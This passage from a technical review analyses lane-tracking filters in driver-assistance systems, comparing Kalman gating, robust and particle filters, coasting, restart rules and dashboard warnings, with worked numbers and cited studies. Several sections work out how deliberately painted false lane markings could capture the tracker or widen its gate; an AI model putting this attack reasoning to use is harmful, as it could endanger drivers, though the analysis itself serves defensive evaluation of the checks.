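Each detection method has its own measurement noise, and the filter applies each measurement as it arrives. The paper describes no gate on the coefficients from the RANSAC fit. The students argue that assuming a nearly constant lane is reasonable because the car drives slowly and the frame rate is high. On their test course, Zeus drove at 2.5 m/s and processed 26 frames a second, so it moved about 10 cm per frame, compared with 1.53 m for the car in the worked case.

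At motorway speed, a constant prediction and a tight gate don't work well together. Suppose the car really drifts sideways at 0.29 m/s, which takes it to its lane line in 2.5 seconds. With a gain of 0.1, the estimate lags and the innovation settles at about 15 cm. Ordinary noise then pushes about 13% of good frames outside the 26 cm gate, instead of 1%. If the driver changes lanes in five seconds, the average innovation exceeds the gate after about 0.6 seconds, and the filter loses the markings just as the car is moving across them. A filter that tracks heading avoids most of this lag, so it is more accurate and can use a tighter gate, which improves security.

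Zeus also shows how a second sensor can limit errors. In tests with lens flare, the root mean square error of the lane centre was 0.27 m with an image filter alone, 0.16 m with a laser scanner alone and 0.13 m with both. Lens flare affects only the camera, because the scanner detects markings by how well their paint reflects infrared light. False lines in real road paint would probably appear in both sensors, and the filter would then treat their agreement as confirmation.

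### Giving outliers less weight

A gate gives each innovation either full weight or none, so it can accept one of 25 cm and reject one of 27 cm. Robust Kalman filters instead reduce the weight gradually as the innovation grows.

One way to make a Kalman filter less sensitive to sudden jumps is to change the assumed measurement noise. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) bases its filter on a normal variance mixture, in which the noise is normally distributed but its variance is random. Under this model, most measurements are accurate and an occasional one is very poor. A large innovation suggests that the measurement has a high variance, so the filter should give it less weight. *Robust Filtering* (2025) describes a method that estimates an outlier indicator for each measured quantity. An indicator of 1 leaves the ordinary Kalman update unchanged. As the indicator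 approaches zero, the gain for that quantity also approaches zero, while the other quantities in the same measurement keep their gains.

A simple rule shows the effect in the worked case. Whenever d² exceeds 6.63, the software increases the measurement noise until d² equals 6.63. The 1 m jump then moves the estimate by 7 mm, compared with 100 mm in a plain filter and 0 mm with a gate. A 0.3 m jump moves it by 22 mm. The estimate moves most, by 26 mm, when the jump is at the edge of the old gate, and moves less for larger jumps.

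If the false measurement persists, though, the estimate follows it. Each down-weighted frame provides little information, so the uncertainty grows and the filter gives later frames more weight. The estimate moves by more than the departure margin after 36 frames, or 1.8 seconds, compared with 13 frames for the plain filter. The added delay is useful, but the total is still less than the driver's 2.5 seconds.

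Whether that behaviour is good depends on which line is real. When temporary markings shift a lane sideways at roadworks, a hard gate rejects the correct lines until the gate widens enough to accept them or another rule resets the filter, while the robust filter adapts within two seconds. A robust filter seems preferable for accidental errors, which are mostly brief. A hard gate rejects a deliberate false marking for longer, provided that the prediction stays accurate and something eventually determines which line is real.

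### Gating biases the filter's own statistics

Engineers often use the average of d² to check their noise settings. For a correctly tuned filter, this average should equal the number of measured quantities. But a gate removes the largest values, so the average over accepted measurements is below that number even when every setting is correct.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives the size of this effect. Gating multiplies the covariance of the innovations by a factor that depends only on the threshold and the number of measured quantities. For two quantities, the factor is 0.84 with a gate that accepts 95% of good measurements and 0.95 with a 99% gate. Applying Or's formula to a single quantity gives 0.76 and 0.92, so a filter that tracks only the offset is affected more.

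The bias causes trouble when software adjusts the noise settings automatically. Because the accepted innovations are smaller than expected, the software underestimates the sensor's noise and reduces R. This narrows the gate, so the filter rejects more good measurements and the remaining innovations are smaller still.

Or's test used 1,200 simulated runs of 120 steps each, with an object moving at nearly constant velocity, no outliers and a 95% gate. Automatic tuning reduced the measurement variance to 0.80 times its true value. The filter then used 91.0% of the measurements, compared with 93.6% for a gated filter with fixed, correct settings. Dividing d² by the known factor before tuning brought the variance to 1.04 times its true value. This correction also lowered the average position error, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for that improvement is weaker than the evidence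 for the variance bias.

Every measurement in the simulation was genuine, so the most accurate filter was the one with no gate. Its average position error was 3.3 units, compared with 5.4 for the gated filter with correct fixed settings. A gate therefore reduces accuracy on every ordinary drive and helps only when something goes wrong.

In the worked case, reducing the measurement variance to 0.80 of its true value would change the filter only slightly, narrowing the gate from 26 cm to 23 cm and raising the gain from 0.10 to 0.11. The same mechanism can also widen the gate. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) describes a filter for radio positioning that combines a 99% gate with automatic tuning. When the recent average of d² drifts from its expected value, the filter rescales both process noise and measurement noise by a factor between 0.5 and 2. If a lane filter worked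 this way, an attacker could raise the average with a stretch of slightly irregular markings, each within the gate. The filter would then increase its noise settings, widening the gate before the main false marking appeared.

A related bias appears when several candidates fall inside the gate and the software picks the one nearest to the prediction. In Or's calculation, the average d² of the chosen candidate drops from 1.69 to 0.91 when there are two equally good candidates. The small innovations make the filter look very accurate, but they result from the selection.

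For lanes, a bigger problem is that the candidates may be different lines. If the real line and a false one both lie within 26 cm of the prediction, choosing the nearer one discards the other, and the next prediction starts from that choice. Averaging them instead gives a lane centre that neither line supports. *Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering* (2017) makes a related point, arguing that a Kalman filter is unsuitable for lane tracking because its measurement model is a single bell curve, which cannot faithfully represent the output of lane detectors.

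## Particle filters and competing lane hypotheses

After a road is repainted, faded old lane lines may still be visible beside the fresh ones, as Huang and Teller note in *Probabilistic lane estimation for autonomous driving using basis curves*. When two lines look plausible, a Kalman filter has to choose one or average them. Isard and Blake (1998), in *CONDENSATION*, gave this limitation as the reason Kalman filters do poorly in cluttered images, and proposed a particle filter instead.

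### Many guesses at once

A particle filter tracks hundreds or thousands of guesses, called particles. For lane tracking, each particle is a complete lane with its own offset, direction, curvature and width. For every frame, the software does the following:

1. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. This is called resampling. It copies heavy particles several times and drops many of the light ones.
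2. It moves each particle by the car's measured motion, as a Kalman filter does with its single estimate.
3. It adds a small random change to each particle, so that copies separate.
4. It compares each particle with the image or the detected lines and gives it a new weight.

The weight is

wᵢ ∝ p(z | xᵢ)

which is the probability of the measurement z if the lane were xᵢ. The software scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Where the particles are dense and heavy, the lane probably lies. Two candidate lines produce two clusters, and the filter can carry both until later frames favour one.

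Southall and Taylor applied this to highways in *Stochastic road shape estimation* (2001). Each of their particles has six numbers, the five lane quantities from the Kalman example and the camera's tilt. The software scores a particle by drawing its two lane lines into the image and adding up points for how close they run to detected marking pixels. It first fits offset, direction, width and tilt with 550 particles in the near part of the image, then adds curvature with 1,450 particles farther out, where false detections are more common. It ran at 10.5 frames a second on a desktop computer of the time.

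The system limits all six numbers to physically realistic values, so bounds on curvature and width can apply to every guess before it is scored. The system also builds each guess as a pair of parallel lines. Southall and Taylor tried the system on several hours of driving but give no accuracy figures because they had no independent measurement of the true lane. The most frequent failure they report is a lag of a few frames at the start and end of bends.

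Apostoloff and Zelinsky (2003), in *Robust vision based lane tracking using multiple cues and particle filtering*, combined several visual cues in a tracker that ran at 15 frames a second. They report that it copes with shadows, unreliable markings and sudden changes of road type. Fletcher, Petersson and Zelinsky, in *Driver Assistance Systems based on Vision In and Out of Vehicles*, describe the cues as edges, road colour, vanishing points and plausible road shapes. Their version estimated road width, offset and direction, but not yet curvature.

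A controller needs a single lane estimate. Southall and Taylor use the mean of the particles. When the particles form two clusters of equal weight around different lines, the mean falls between the lines, where there is no marking. Choosing the heavier cluster avoids this, but the estimate then jumps whenever the other cluster becomes heavier.

### Huang and Wang's comparison

In *Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering*, Huang and Wang argue against modeling a lane detector's errors with a single bell curve. They collected these errors over time in three videos and found lopsided distributions. They attribute this to the detector passing on only its strongest line, which is often a false one on a messy road. Errors from a real line scatter around the true position, but a false line gives almost no information about where that position is.

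They therefore keep every line that scores above a fairly low threshold, and turn the K candidates into one distribution with K peaks:

p(z | x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; yₖ, C)

Here yₖ is the position and angle of candidate k in the image, and N is a bell curve around it with a fixed covariance C. The weight wₖ is proportional to 1/(d_car × d_focus), where d_car is how far the line passes from the car and d_focus is how far it passes from the point where parallel lane lines meet in the image. Lines that are far from the car or point in an unlikely direction therefore get less weight.

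Huang and Wang compared this with a Kalman filter on five videos of 49 to 80 frames, or three to five seconds each. They marked the true lines by hand and measured the mean square error in position and angle for the left and right lines, which makes 20 comparisons. The particle filter had the lower error in 14. Where the Kalman filter won, the difference was small. The largest gains were on right-hand lines:

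| Right-line position, error in squared pixels | Kalman filter | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|
| Video A | 46.5 | 27.1 |
| Video B | 50.5 | 14.0 |
| Video C | 72.3 | 19.7 |
| Video D | 35.8 | 5.9 |
| Video E | 2.4 | 3.3 |

In video A, side roads interrupt the markings, and the detector tends to pick strong background edges instead. If these edges persist for several frames, the Kalman filter converges on them and cannot recover.

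However, the comparison changes the input as well as the filter. The Kalman filter received one line per frame, while the particle filter received all the candidates with sensible weights. Huang and Wang also describe no gate on the Kalman filter, and a gate would have rejected at least the sudden switches. The results are good evidence for keeping several candidates, but weaker evidence that particles are the best way to do it.

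In two simulations of radio systems that track vehicles rather than lane lines, the better filter depended on the task. In *Integrated Sensing, Computing and Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (2025), an extended Kalman filter was more accurate than a particle filter with 1,000 particles for one vehicle at constant speed. In *Near-Field Integrated Sensing, Computing and Semantic Communication in Digital Twin-Assisted Vehicular Networks* (2026), a particle filter with 500 particles outperformed two kinds of Kalman filter with up to 20 vehicles, and using 2,000 particles made little difference. A single clear lane is closer to the first task. Particle filters are worth the extra computation when the measurements are consistent with several answers.

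### A false line beside a true one

In the worked case, the real left line is 1.8 m from the middle of the car. A false line branches off it and then runs parallel, 0.8 m closer to the car. Of 1,000 particles, 900 have stayed with the real line and 100 have followed the false one.

A particle on a clearly visible line scores 1 in each frame. A particle on bare road still scores 0.2, because detectors sometimes miss real lines. If the false line is brighter, a particle on it scores 1.5. The table shows the false line's share of the total weight, ignoring random variation from resampling.

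| Frames | Time | Both equally visible | False line brighter | True line hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.05 s | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 10% | 20% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 10% | 46% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 10% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 s | 10% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

When both lines are equally visible, the particle filter keeps the older lane as the leading hypothesis and the new one as an alternative, which a Kalman filter cannot do. But if the new line is modestly brighter, it takes the lead in six frames, because the ratio of its share to the older lane's grows by a factor of 1.5 every frame.

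This growth comes from Isard and Blake's explicit assumption that measurements in different frames are independent. The assumption is reasonable for random noise, but when one strip of paint appears in ten frames, the filter counts it as ten independent pieces of evidence and multiplies its advantage by 58. Taking the square root of every score would double the time the false line needs to gain the same advantage, but it would also slow the response to real changes.

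Huang and Wang's rule would give this false line more weight even without extra brightness. The line is closer to the car, and it points in the right direction, so the second distance does not lower its weight. The ratio is 1.8/1.0 = 1.8 per frame, and the false line overtakes the true one after four frames. The rule does help against a false line outside the lane.

Without a score for bare road, a false line can move the estimate when the real line is hidden, even if no particle is near the false one. Suppose all the particles lie around the real line with a spread of 10 cm, and the only detection is 0.8 m away with the same spread. Every particle fits the detection badly, but scaling the weights to add up to 1 removes that information. The few particles closest to the detection, about 0.3 m from the real line, receive nearly all the weight, and the estimate moves there in one frame. Giving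 every particle a minimum score prevents this. Southall and Taylor get a similar effect by assuming an error distribution with long tails.

### How resampling deletes the true line

The true line's share in the table could in principle recover if the false strip ended and the real line reappeared, because the same multiplication would then increase it. But the filter has only 1,000 particles. With the true line hidden, the expected number of particles on it falls below one after six frames, or 9 m of road. With a brighter false line, this takes 23 frames. Once no particles remain on the true line, resampling has none to copy there, and the random changes are far too small to move a particle 0.8 m back.

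A particle filter can lose one of two lane hypotheses by chance, even when the measurements support both equally. King and Forsyth (2000), in *How Does CONDENSATION Behave with a Finite Number of Samples?*, studied two positions that fit every measurement equally well. Each resampling slightly changes the number of particles at each position by chance, and nothing restores the balance. The same mathematics describes how a gene variant dies out in a small population. Starting from an even split, one position loses all its particles after about 1.4N frames on average, where N is the total number of particles. At 20 frames a second, that is 7 seconds for 100 particles and 70 seconds for 1,000.

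Each position's chance of ending up with all the particles equals the share it starts with. The false line in the first column of the table therefore has a 10% chance of replacing the real one, even though it never looks better.

King and Forsyth also simulated a slowly moving object and its mirror image with 100 particles. One run lost the first position after about 25 frames, and another lost the second after about 15. Each run looked stable, so a steady lane estimate does not show that the filter has kept the correct hypothesis. In another test, the particles gathered in tight clusters even though the measurements contained no information. On a road with every marking covered, such a cluster could be mistaken for a confident lane estimate.

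Resampling less often reduces the random losses. Software can calculate the effective number of particles, 1/Σwᵢ², and resample only when it drops too low. With two equally visible lines, the weights stay nearly equal, so resampling is rarely necessary. This method does not help when the true line is hidden, because the weights are then very unequal.

Better placement of the particles also helps. In synthetic tests, Maskell and Julier (2013), in *Optimised proposals for improved propagation of multi-modal distributions in particle filters*, found that a small number of well-placed particles could outperform a larger number placed naively. *Learning to Bias* (2026) trains this placement and tests it on a simulated robot that measures its distance to a single landmark, so different positions can fit the same data. The trained filter preserved these alternative positions more reliably than the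 competing filters. In that test, though, the robot's movement eventually makes one position fit better, whereas a false line parallel to the real one may fit the car's movement equally well for its whole length.

### Fresh particles and easier capture

The usual remedy is to replace some particles in every frame with new ones drawn from a wide range of possible lanes. Southall and Taylor replace 5%. *Probabilistic Lane Tracking in Difficult Road Scenarios Using Stereovision* (Danescu and Nedevschi, 2009) replaces 10%, in case the tracked lane is wrong or a better one appears at a fork or lane change. The filter then needs no separate restart procedure. A validation step checks that the particles have settled on a lane before the software reports one.

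Fresh particles also land on false lines. Suppose the software redraws 100 of its 1,000 particles in each frame, spread evenly over 4 m of possible positions for the left line. If a particle within 10 cm counts as being on a line, five new particles land on each line per frame. This time the false line appears suddenly, 0.8 m from the real one, with about 0.1% of the weight. The scores are the same as before.

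| Time | Both equally visible | False line brighter | True line hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 3% | 11% | 92% |
| 0.5 s | 5% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 s | 10% | 96% | 97% |
| 2.5 s | 21% | 97% | 97% |

Without fresh particles, all three columns would stay at zero. No particle would be close enough to the false line to find it, and with a minimum score for bare road, the filter would continue on the predicted lane. But it also couldn't find the correct lane after a sudden real change.

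The first column shows a less obvious drawback. The false line gains weight even though it looks no better than the real one, because the fresh particles favor neither line and gradually erase the real line's earlier advantage. In the long run, each line gets about half the weight.

The benefit comes when the real line reappears. If it has been hidden for half a second and the false strip ends just as it returns, the five fresh particles on the real line regain the lead within three frames. If the false strip continues beside the real line, recovery is much slower, and the real line is back to only 10% after a second.

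Larger random changes have a similar effect. With a spread of 10 cm, practically no particles are within 10 cm of the false line, but with a spread of 30 cm, eight or nine in a thousand are, which is more than the fresh particles supply.

Southall and Taylor draw a tenth of their 550 near-field particles directly from straight lines detected in the current image. This speeds up recovery on ordinary roads, but a bright false line can attract dozens of particles in the first frame. Correct weighting should cancel any probability the false line gains from these extra particles, but the line is still certain to be among the candidates.

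### Evidence that favours the real lane

A particle filter can therefore keep the old lane as an alternative for a while, and two separate clusters of particles are a warning that something is wrong. However, the filter has only the scores to distinguish the genuine line from the false one. Heidarizadeh likewise notes that particles may gather around the best lane without a separate check on each measurement, but only if the system can validate a lane candidate.

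Newer methods handle competing hypotheses more explicitly. *Bayesian Simultaneous Localization and Multi-Lane Tracking Using Onboard Sensors* (2024) uses particles for the car's path and gives each one a set of hypotheses about the surrounding lane lines. *B²F-Map* (2026) can assign a detected marking point partly to one line and partly to another. This reduces the damage from an early wrong choice, but real and false paint are still input as the same kind of detection.

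Robots in vineyards face a similar problem because the rows are parallel and look alike. *Semantic Landmark Particle Filter for Robot Localisation in Vineyards* (2026) reports that filters using only geometry can settle on the neighbouring row, where the measured distances also fit. When recognised landmarks were added to the particle scores, the wrong clusters of particles collapsed once the landmarks came back into view. In one experiment, the older methods switched rows less often but placed the robot in the correct row less of the time.

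For lanes, Apostoloff and Zelinsky's method of combining evidence could serve this purpose. It multiplies the scores from different types of evidence if they are independent. Suppose the road edge fits the real lane twice as well as the false one. The false line's factor of 1.5 per frame then drops to 0.75, and its share shrinks from 10% to under 1% in ten frames instead of growing to 86%. An attacker who paints a line brighter than the real one still cannot move the kerb. The kerb has to be visible, and the software needs the expected distance between the kerb and the lane.

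## What happens after a lane estimate is rejected

A check that rejects a lane estimate does not supply a better one, and the car in the worked case covers another 1.53 m before the next frame. The software can respond in five ways:

- Coast, which means continuing on the predicted lane.
- Hold the vehicle's last path by keeping the steering where it was.
- Warn the driver.
- Hand over control to the driver.
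- Restart the tracker from whatever the camera detects now.

A system can combine these, for example by coasting while it warns and then handing over.

Holding the last path is the simplest response, but it preserves any small correction the car was making. In the worked case, a sideways acceleration of only 0.24 m/s² takes the car to its lane line in 2.5 seconds. Coasting avoids this because the software tracks where the car is in the predicted lane and keeps steering towards the lane's centre.

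Some software freezes the lane polynomial instead. *Representing Lanes as Arc-length-based Parametric Curves to Facilitate Estimation in Vehicle Control* (2022) notes that this works only very briefly, because the coefficients describe the lane relative to a car that is moving and turning. If the last good frame put the lane centre 0.2 m to the left, the controller steers left, but the frozen estimate still puts the centre 0.2 m to the left after the car reaches it.

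There are two reasons to coast for a while before handing control to the driver, even though an immediate handover seems more cautious. Kang, Kee and Chung (2017), in *Fault-tolerant scheme for vision-based lane keeping system*, write that lane-keeping systems release control immediately when the camera fails. If the car then continues straight on a bend of 1,000 m radius, it reaches its lane line in 1.25 seconds, half the driver's reaction time. Frequent cancellations also inconvenience drivers, according to *Development of Lane estimator using the vehicle's kinematic motion*.

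### How a coasting error grows

Suppose the last accepted estimate has an offset error e₀, a direction error δψ in radians and a curvature error δκ. If the car follows the predicted lane exactly, after a distance s it is

e = e₀ + δψ·s + ½δκ·s²

away from the true lane centre, where s = vt. The direction error grows in proportion to time, and the curvature error with its square. A yaw-rate error of b radians per second adds another ½vbt², because the software loses track of which way the car is pointing.

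The table applies this to the worked case, assuming no initial offset error. The 0.2° and 0.00012 per metre are typical single-frame errors for the lane centre when the software fits a parabola to each line, using the ten points and 5 cm noise from earlier.

| Error when coasting begins | After 1 s | After 2.5 s | Time to the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, 0.2° | 0.11 m | 0.27 m | 6.9 s |
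| Direction, 0.55° | 0.29 m | 0.73 m | 2.5 s |
| Curvature, 0.00012 per metre | 0.06 m | 0.35 m | 3.6 s |
| Yaw rate, 0.1° per second | 0.03 m | 0.17 m | 5.2 s |
| Direction 0.2° and curvature 0.00012, same side | 0.16 m | 0.62 m | 2.8 s |

The last row is pessimistic because direction and curvature errors in a fitted parabola mostly have opposite signs, since the curve has to pass near the points. The errors therefore partly cancel, and the typical error is 3 cm at 50 m and 14 cm at 76 m. It reaches the margin after 4.5 seconds, or after 3.5 seconds in the worst 5% of cases.

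The road can also change beyond the part the camera saw. The car reaches the end of a 50 m view in 1.6 seconds. If the road starts to bend there and tightens as fast as the transition rule allows, a car that continues straight crosses its lane line 3.6 seconds after coasting began, even if the estimate was perfect up to that point.

The worked case therefore allows about three seconds of coasting, barely more than the driver's reaction time, so the warning has to start almost as soon as coasting does. If the software waits one second to see whether a valid lane estimate returns, the driver may have less than two seconds left.

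This assumes that the last accepted estimate was sound. If a false marking has already turned the estimate by 0.55° before a check rejects the marking, the car will cross the line during coasting, even though the check worked.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Research on Lane a Compensation Method Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion*, tested coasting on a cubic lane model. They track the car with satellite positioning and inertial sensors and recalculate the cubic's coefficients from its new position. In a simulation at 90 km/h with repeated camera failures, the direction error stayed within 0.0004 radians (0.02°) and the curvature error within 0.000012 per metre. The paper gives the offset error limit as 2 cm in the text but 1 cm in the results table. If coasting in the worked case began with errors of this size, including the paper's small error in curvature rate, the car would be 10 cm off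 after 2.5 seconds and reach its line after about 7.5 seconds.

They also drove a test car at 60 to 70 km/h on a road with bends of 250 m and 400 m radius, and judged the prediction good on both straights and bends. They consider one second enough for the driver to take over, even on a bend, but Sato and colleagues allow more than twice as long. They acknowledge that the prediction gets worse during long failures.

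*Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025) reports a less favourable figure, a drift of 1.25 cm per metre over one lap of a test track. If all of that drift were sideways, the car in the worked case would reach its line after 59 m, or 1.9 seconds. Drift per metre should be much lower on the motorway, because the car hardly turns in 59 m there, whereas a closed lap turns it through a full circle.

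### When both lines disappear

A hidden lane marking can trigger the same responses as a rejected estimate, even when the software has not detected a false lane. The software can rebuild one missing line from the other, but if both are missing, it can only keep following the predicted lane or return control to the driver.

A short gap in the lines does not cause this, because the camera can see past it. If the camera views the road from 5 m to 50 m ahead, some line stays visible across any gap shorter than 45 m. For the view to contain no lines for three seconds at 110 km/h, about 137 m of both lines must be missing. Snow and wear can easily cause that. Removing that much line is more work for an attacker than painting a false strip, and it would probably cause a handover rather than steer the car out of its lane. However, the estimate gets worse before the lines disappear from view, because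 the last visible points cover only a short stretch of road.

The handover can still be dangerous. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a car on a road that nobody had tampered with, where its system could hardly distinguish the white markings from the pale pavement. The car drifted 0.4 m to the right and later 0.8 m to the left, while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over. The second drift is larger than the departure margin in the worked case.

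Hidden lines also make a tracker more likely to accept a false line that appears after them. Once the tracker reaches its coasting limit, it has no trusted lane to compare new lines with. It has to restart from a new detection, and the first clear line it detects may be the false one.

### When to restart the tracker

A tracker that never restarts can stay on a wrong lane indefinitely. Suppose it is following an old marking 0.8 m to the left of the real line. The real line is then well outside the 26 cm gate of the Kalman filter example, so the tracker rejects it in every frame. If the old marking is still visible, the tracker keeps receiving measurements that match its estimate, so its gate does not widen.

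The usual remedy is to restart the filter after N rejections in a row, as ELAS does after ten. But the filter then also adopts any false line that persists for N + 1 frames. The table shows how long that takes at 20 frames a second and 110 km/h. The last column gives the coasting error by then, using the pessimistic combination of direction and curvature errors.

| Rejected frames, N | Time until the tracker adopts the new line | Road covered | Coasting error |
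|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 s | 8 m | 0.03 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 15 m | 0.07 m |
| 20 | 1 s | 31 m | 0.16 m |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 76 m | 0.62 m |
| 100 | 5 s | 153 m | 1.93 m |

Low values of N protect only against brief faults such as a flash of glare. Even a short mark stays in view for 29 frames if it is visible from 50 m to 5 m ahead. If the detector turns it into a full lane line in all of those frames, the fault outlasts an N of 20. An N of 50 gives the driver time to react, but coasting error then takes up most of the margin. An N of 100 is too high for coasting.

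A gate that widens while measurements are missing also acts as an implicit restart rule. The filter in the earlier example accepted a 1 m jump after 70 missed frames, so it behaved like a tracker that restarts after N = 70 misses.

Counting only consecutive detections favours clean paint, because any frame without a detection resets the count. With N = 20, a freshly painted false line that the camera detects in every frame passes in one second, while a worn real line detected in 90% of frames needs 72 frames on average, or 3.6 seconds. Requiring, say, 20 detections in the last 25 frames would remove most of the worn line's disadvantage.

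In *A Stereovision-Based Probabilistic Lane Tracker for Difficult Road Scenarios*, Danescu, Nedevschi and colleagues use fresh particles to help the tracker adapt faster where the road is discontinuous, but this doesn't settle what counts as good evidence for a new lane.

The car's own motion is better evidence than a line's persistence, because false markings stay in place on the road just as real ones do. When a driver changes lanes, the steering and yaw rate show it, so the software can quickly restart tracking with a new pair of lines. If the lane jumps 0.8 m while the car has driven straight, either the new line is false or the old estimate was wrong. The jump alone is not enough to determine which, so handing over to the driver seems safer than restarting. *Robust Bayesian Detection and Tracking of Lane Boundary Markings for Autonomous Driving* takes a similar approach to missing lanes,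 with a tracker that can declare a detection failure instead of returning a high-risk false line.

### Rejections in ordinary driving

Whenever a strict check causes a handover on a normal road, the driver loses the assistance and may stop trusting it. *Effect of Pavement Markings on Machine Vision Used in ADAS Functions* (2022) attributes the low customer acceptance of lane-departure warning and lane centring to inconsistent detection when markings are poor, the weather changes or something blocks the view.

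Work zones are especially difficult for geometric checks. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes lanes that narrow or shift, shoulders that become lanes, and detours that may be missing from maps. A narrow range of allowed widths or a curvature limit based on a map can then reject the lane that drivers are supposed to follow.

Crews also rarely remove old lines completely. The remains, called ghost markings, can be very conspicuous in some light, according to *Special-Color Pavement Marking for Highway Work Zones*. A ghost lane usually has a normal width, parallel sides and gentle curves, so it passes the geometric checks. A tracker that was following the old lane before the roadworks may even keep following it instead of the new one. Ontario and several European countries paint temporary lines orange or yellow, which would let software give them priority, but an attacker could also paint false lines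 in yellow.

iMOVE Australia (2020) describes a 1,200 km Australian road trial in which common problems included ghost lines, cracked pavement and water on the road. The open-source software in that trial could fill in short missing sections but struggled to get through intersections. MnDOT, Minnesota's transport department, has invited bids to test lane-keeping systems on temporary markings, including raised markers placed where the old line remains.

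Sharp ramps create another conflict. Using a model trained on recorded failures, Wang and colleagues found that the risk of deviation rises significantly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of 167 m), which is three times the motorway curvature limit in the worked case. A strict curvature check would therefore switch the system off on ramps where it already performs poorly. That may be the right decision, but the driver would lose assistance. Not every failure on sharp curves comes from the lane estimate. In one sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m to the right, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits on how hard or how fast the system may steer.

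The response to a rejected estimate can affect how a car behaves at merges and exits. Wang and colleagues recorded an Ioniq 5 that moved 0.4 m to the left at a merge, despite clear lane detection, before the system disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split in two. The researchers suspect that the Ford's software follows whichever line stays unchanged, but they could not inspect it.

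Measured rates depend heavily on the road:

- Elsegood and Mackenzie (2023), in *A review of SA line markings for suitability with lane support systems*, drove two production cars along Victor Harbor Road in South Australia. The cars detected 97.8% of the line markings on average.
- Government of Western Australia (2021) describes a trial in which drivers deliberately drifted over the edge of the lane 189 times. The cars gave an accurate warning in 81% of cases. The rate was 95% at marked centrelines, 90% at marked edge lines and 39% at unmarked road edges.
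- Austroads' *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports an audit of 25,000 km of Australian and New Zealand roads. Most freeways and highways had good enough lines for driver assistance, but significant proportions of the network lacked the left and right lines that lane positioning needs.

On Victor Harbor Road, 2.2% of markings went undetected. At that rate, an hour's driving in the worked case would include about 80 seconds without a detected line. This would do no harm if the misses were scattered over single frames, but one 80-second gap would be far longer than coasting can cover. None of these trials separates lines that the camera missed from lines that a plausibility check rejected, so they show how often the assistance fails on real roads but not how many of those failures the checks cause.

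### Whether the driver finds out

A warning or a handover works only if the driver learns that the lane estimate has become unreliable. Production cars show this mainly through the lane symbol on the dashboard. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Pennsylvania State University, examined how reliable that symbol is in 39,800 seconds of real driving by 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. The recordings come from a subset of *OpenLKA* that collects difficult driving, which Wang and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not independent.

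Nobody knows for each second whether the markings were really visible enough. Yang and colleagues therefore compare three imperfect signals:

- whether the car's displayed status is "not detected"
- whether openpilot, running on a separate windscreen camera, has a lane confidence below 0.5
- whether the driver steers unusually hard within the next three seconds, meaning above the 95th percentile for that vehicle

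They combine these in a latent-class model, a method that medical researchers use to evaluate tests when no perfect test exists. It assumes that perception is either good or degraded in each second. Each signal has a sensitivity Se, the probability that it flags a degraded second, and a specificity Sp, the probability that it stays quiet in a good one. If π is the share of degraded seconds, all three signals flag the same second with probability

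π·Se₁Se₂Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

The three signals have eight possible combinations, each with a similar equation. The model adjusts its seven unknowns until the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones.

| Make | Degraded seconds that the status reports | Good seconds with status "detected" | Low-confidence episodes never reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 84% | 50% |
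| Toyota and Lexus | 46% | 75% | 50% |
| Hyundai | 44% | 89% | 54% |
| Honda | 79% | 98% | 10% |

The last column, which does not depend on the model, counts periods of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low and the car never displayed "not detected". When a car did report the problem, it usually did so within a second, so most failures are missing reports rather than late ones.

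The model's weak point is its assumption that the three signals make independent errors, because two cameras facing the same glare probably fail together. The eight frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. The model has seven unknowns, which leaves no spare data for testing the assumption. When Yang and colleagues refitted the model with several assumed correlations, the overall sensitivity fell to between 39% and 45%. A simpler count also supports the result, since the status was "not detected" in 45% of the seconds with low openpilot confidence. The comparison between makes is less certain, because the cars drove different routes and the Honda data come from only one car model.

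The status also raises many false alarms. Only 30% of the "not detected" seconds were degraded, and the share would probably be lower in routine driving. A driver who sees the symbol disappear for no visible reason has little reason to react the next time it does.

For 216 seconds per hour of driving, the display showed "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low. In 78% of these seconds the driver was already in control, mostly in sharp turns. In the rest, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the driver was also not in control but both systems indicated good detection. Part of this increase may be measurement noise, because the position comes from openpilot's lane lines, which are less reliable when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference on clear markings and in daylight, but openpilot's confidence was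 low in those seconds too.

Coasting may not last long enough to cover an outage. The median "not detected" period lasted 5 seconds for Hyundai on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones, and 3 to 4 seconds for Honda. The one-minute recordings cut off many of the longer periods. If the lane estimate is unusable for as long as these periods lasted, three seconds of coasting will often end before the lines return, and the driver will have to take over.

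A bright false line would probably not trigger this warning, because the status depends on whether the system detects a line. If the camera clearly detects a false marking, the system shows the same "detected" symbol as it would for a real one.

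## How much error the checks together still allow

If a false marking triggers no warning, the driver's safety depends on how fast the checks let the lane estimate move. An attacker has to stay within all the checks at once, so their combined allowance is the fastest sideways drift that none of them stops. The drift rates and times below are calculated for the worked case, not measured on a car.

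If only one of the two lines is false, the width check alone keeps the car in a 3.6 m lane, because the lane centre can move by at most 0.45 m. Two straight, parallel lines that both point in the wrong direction are harder to handle, because they pass the width and curvature checks and leave only the tracking filter to limit the error.

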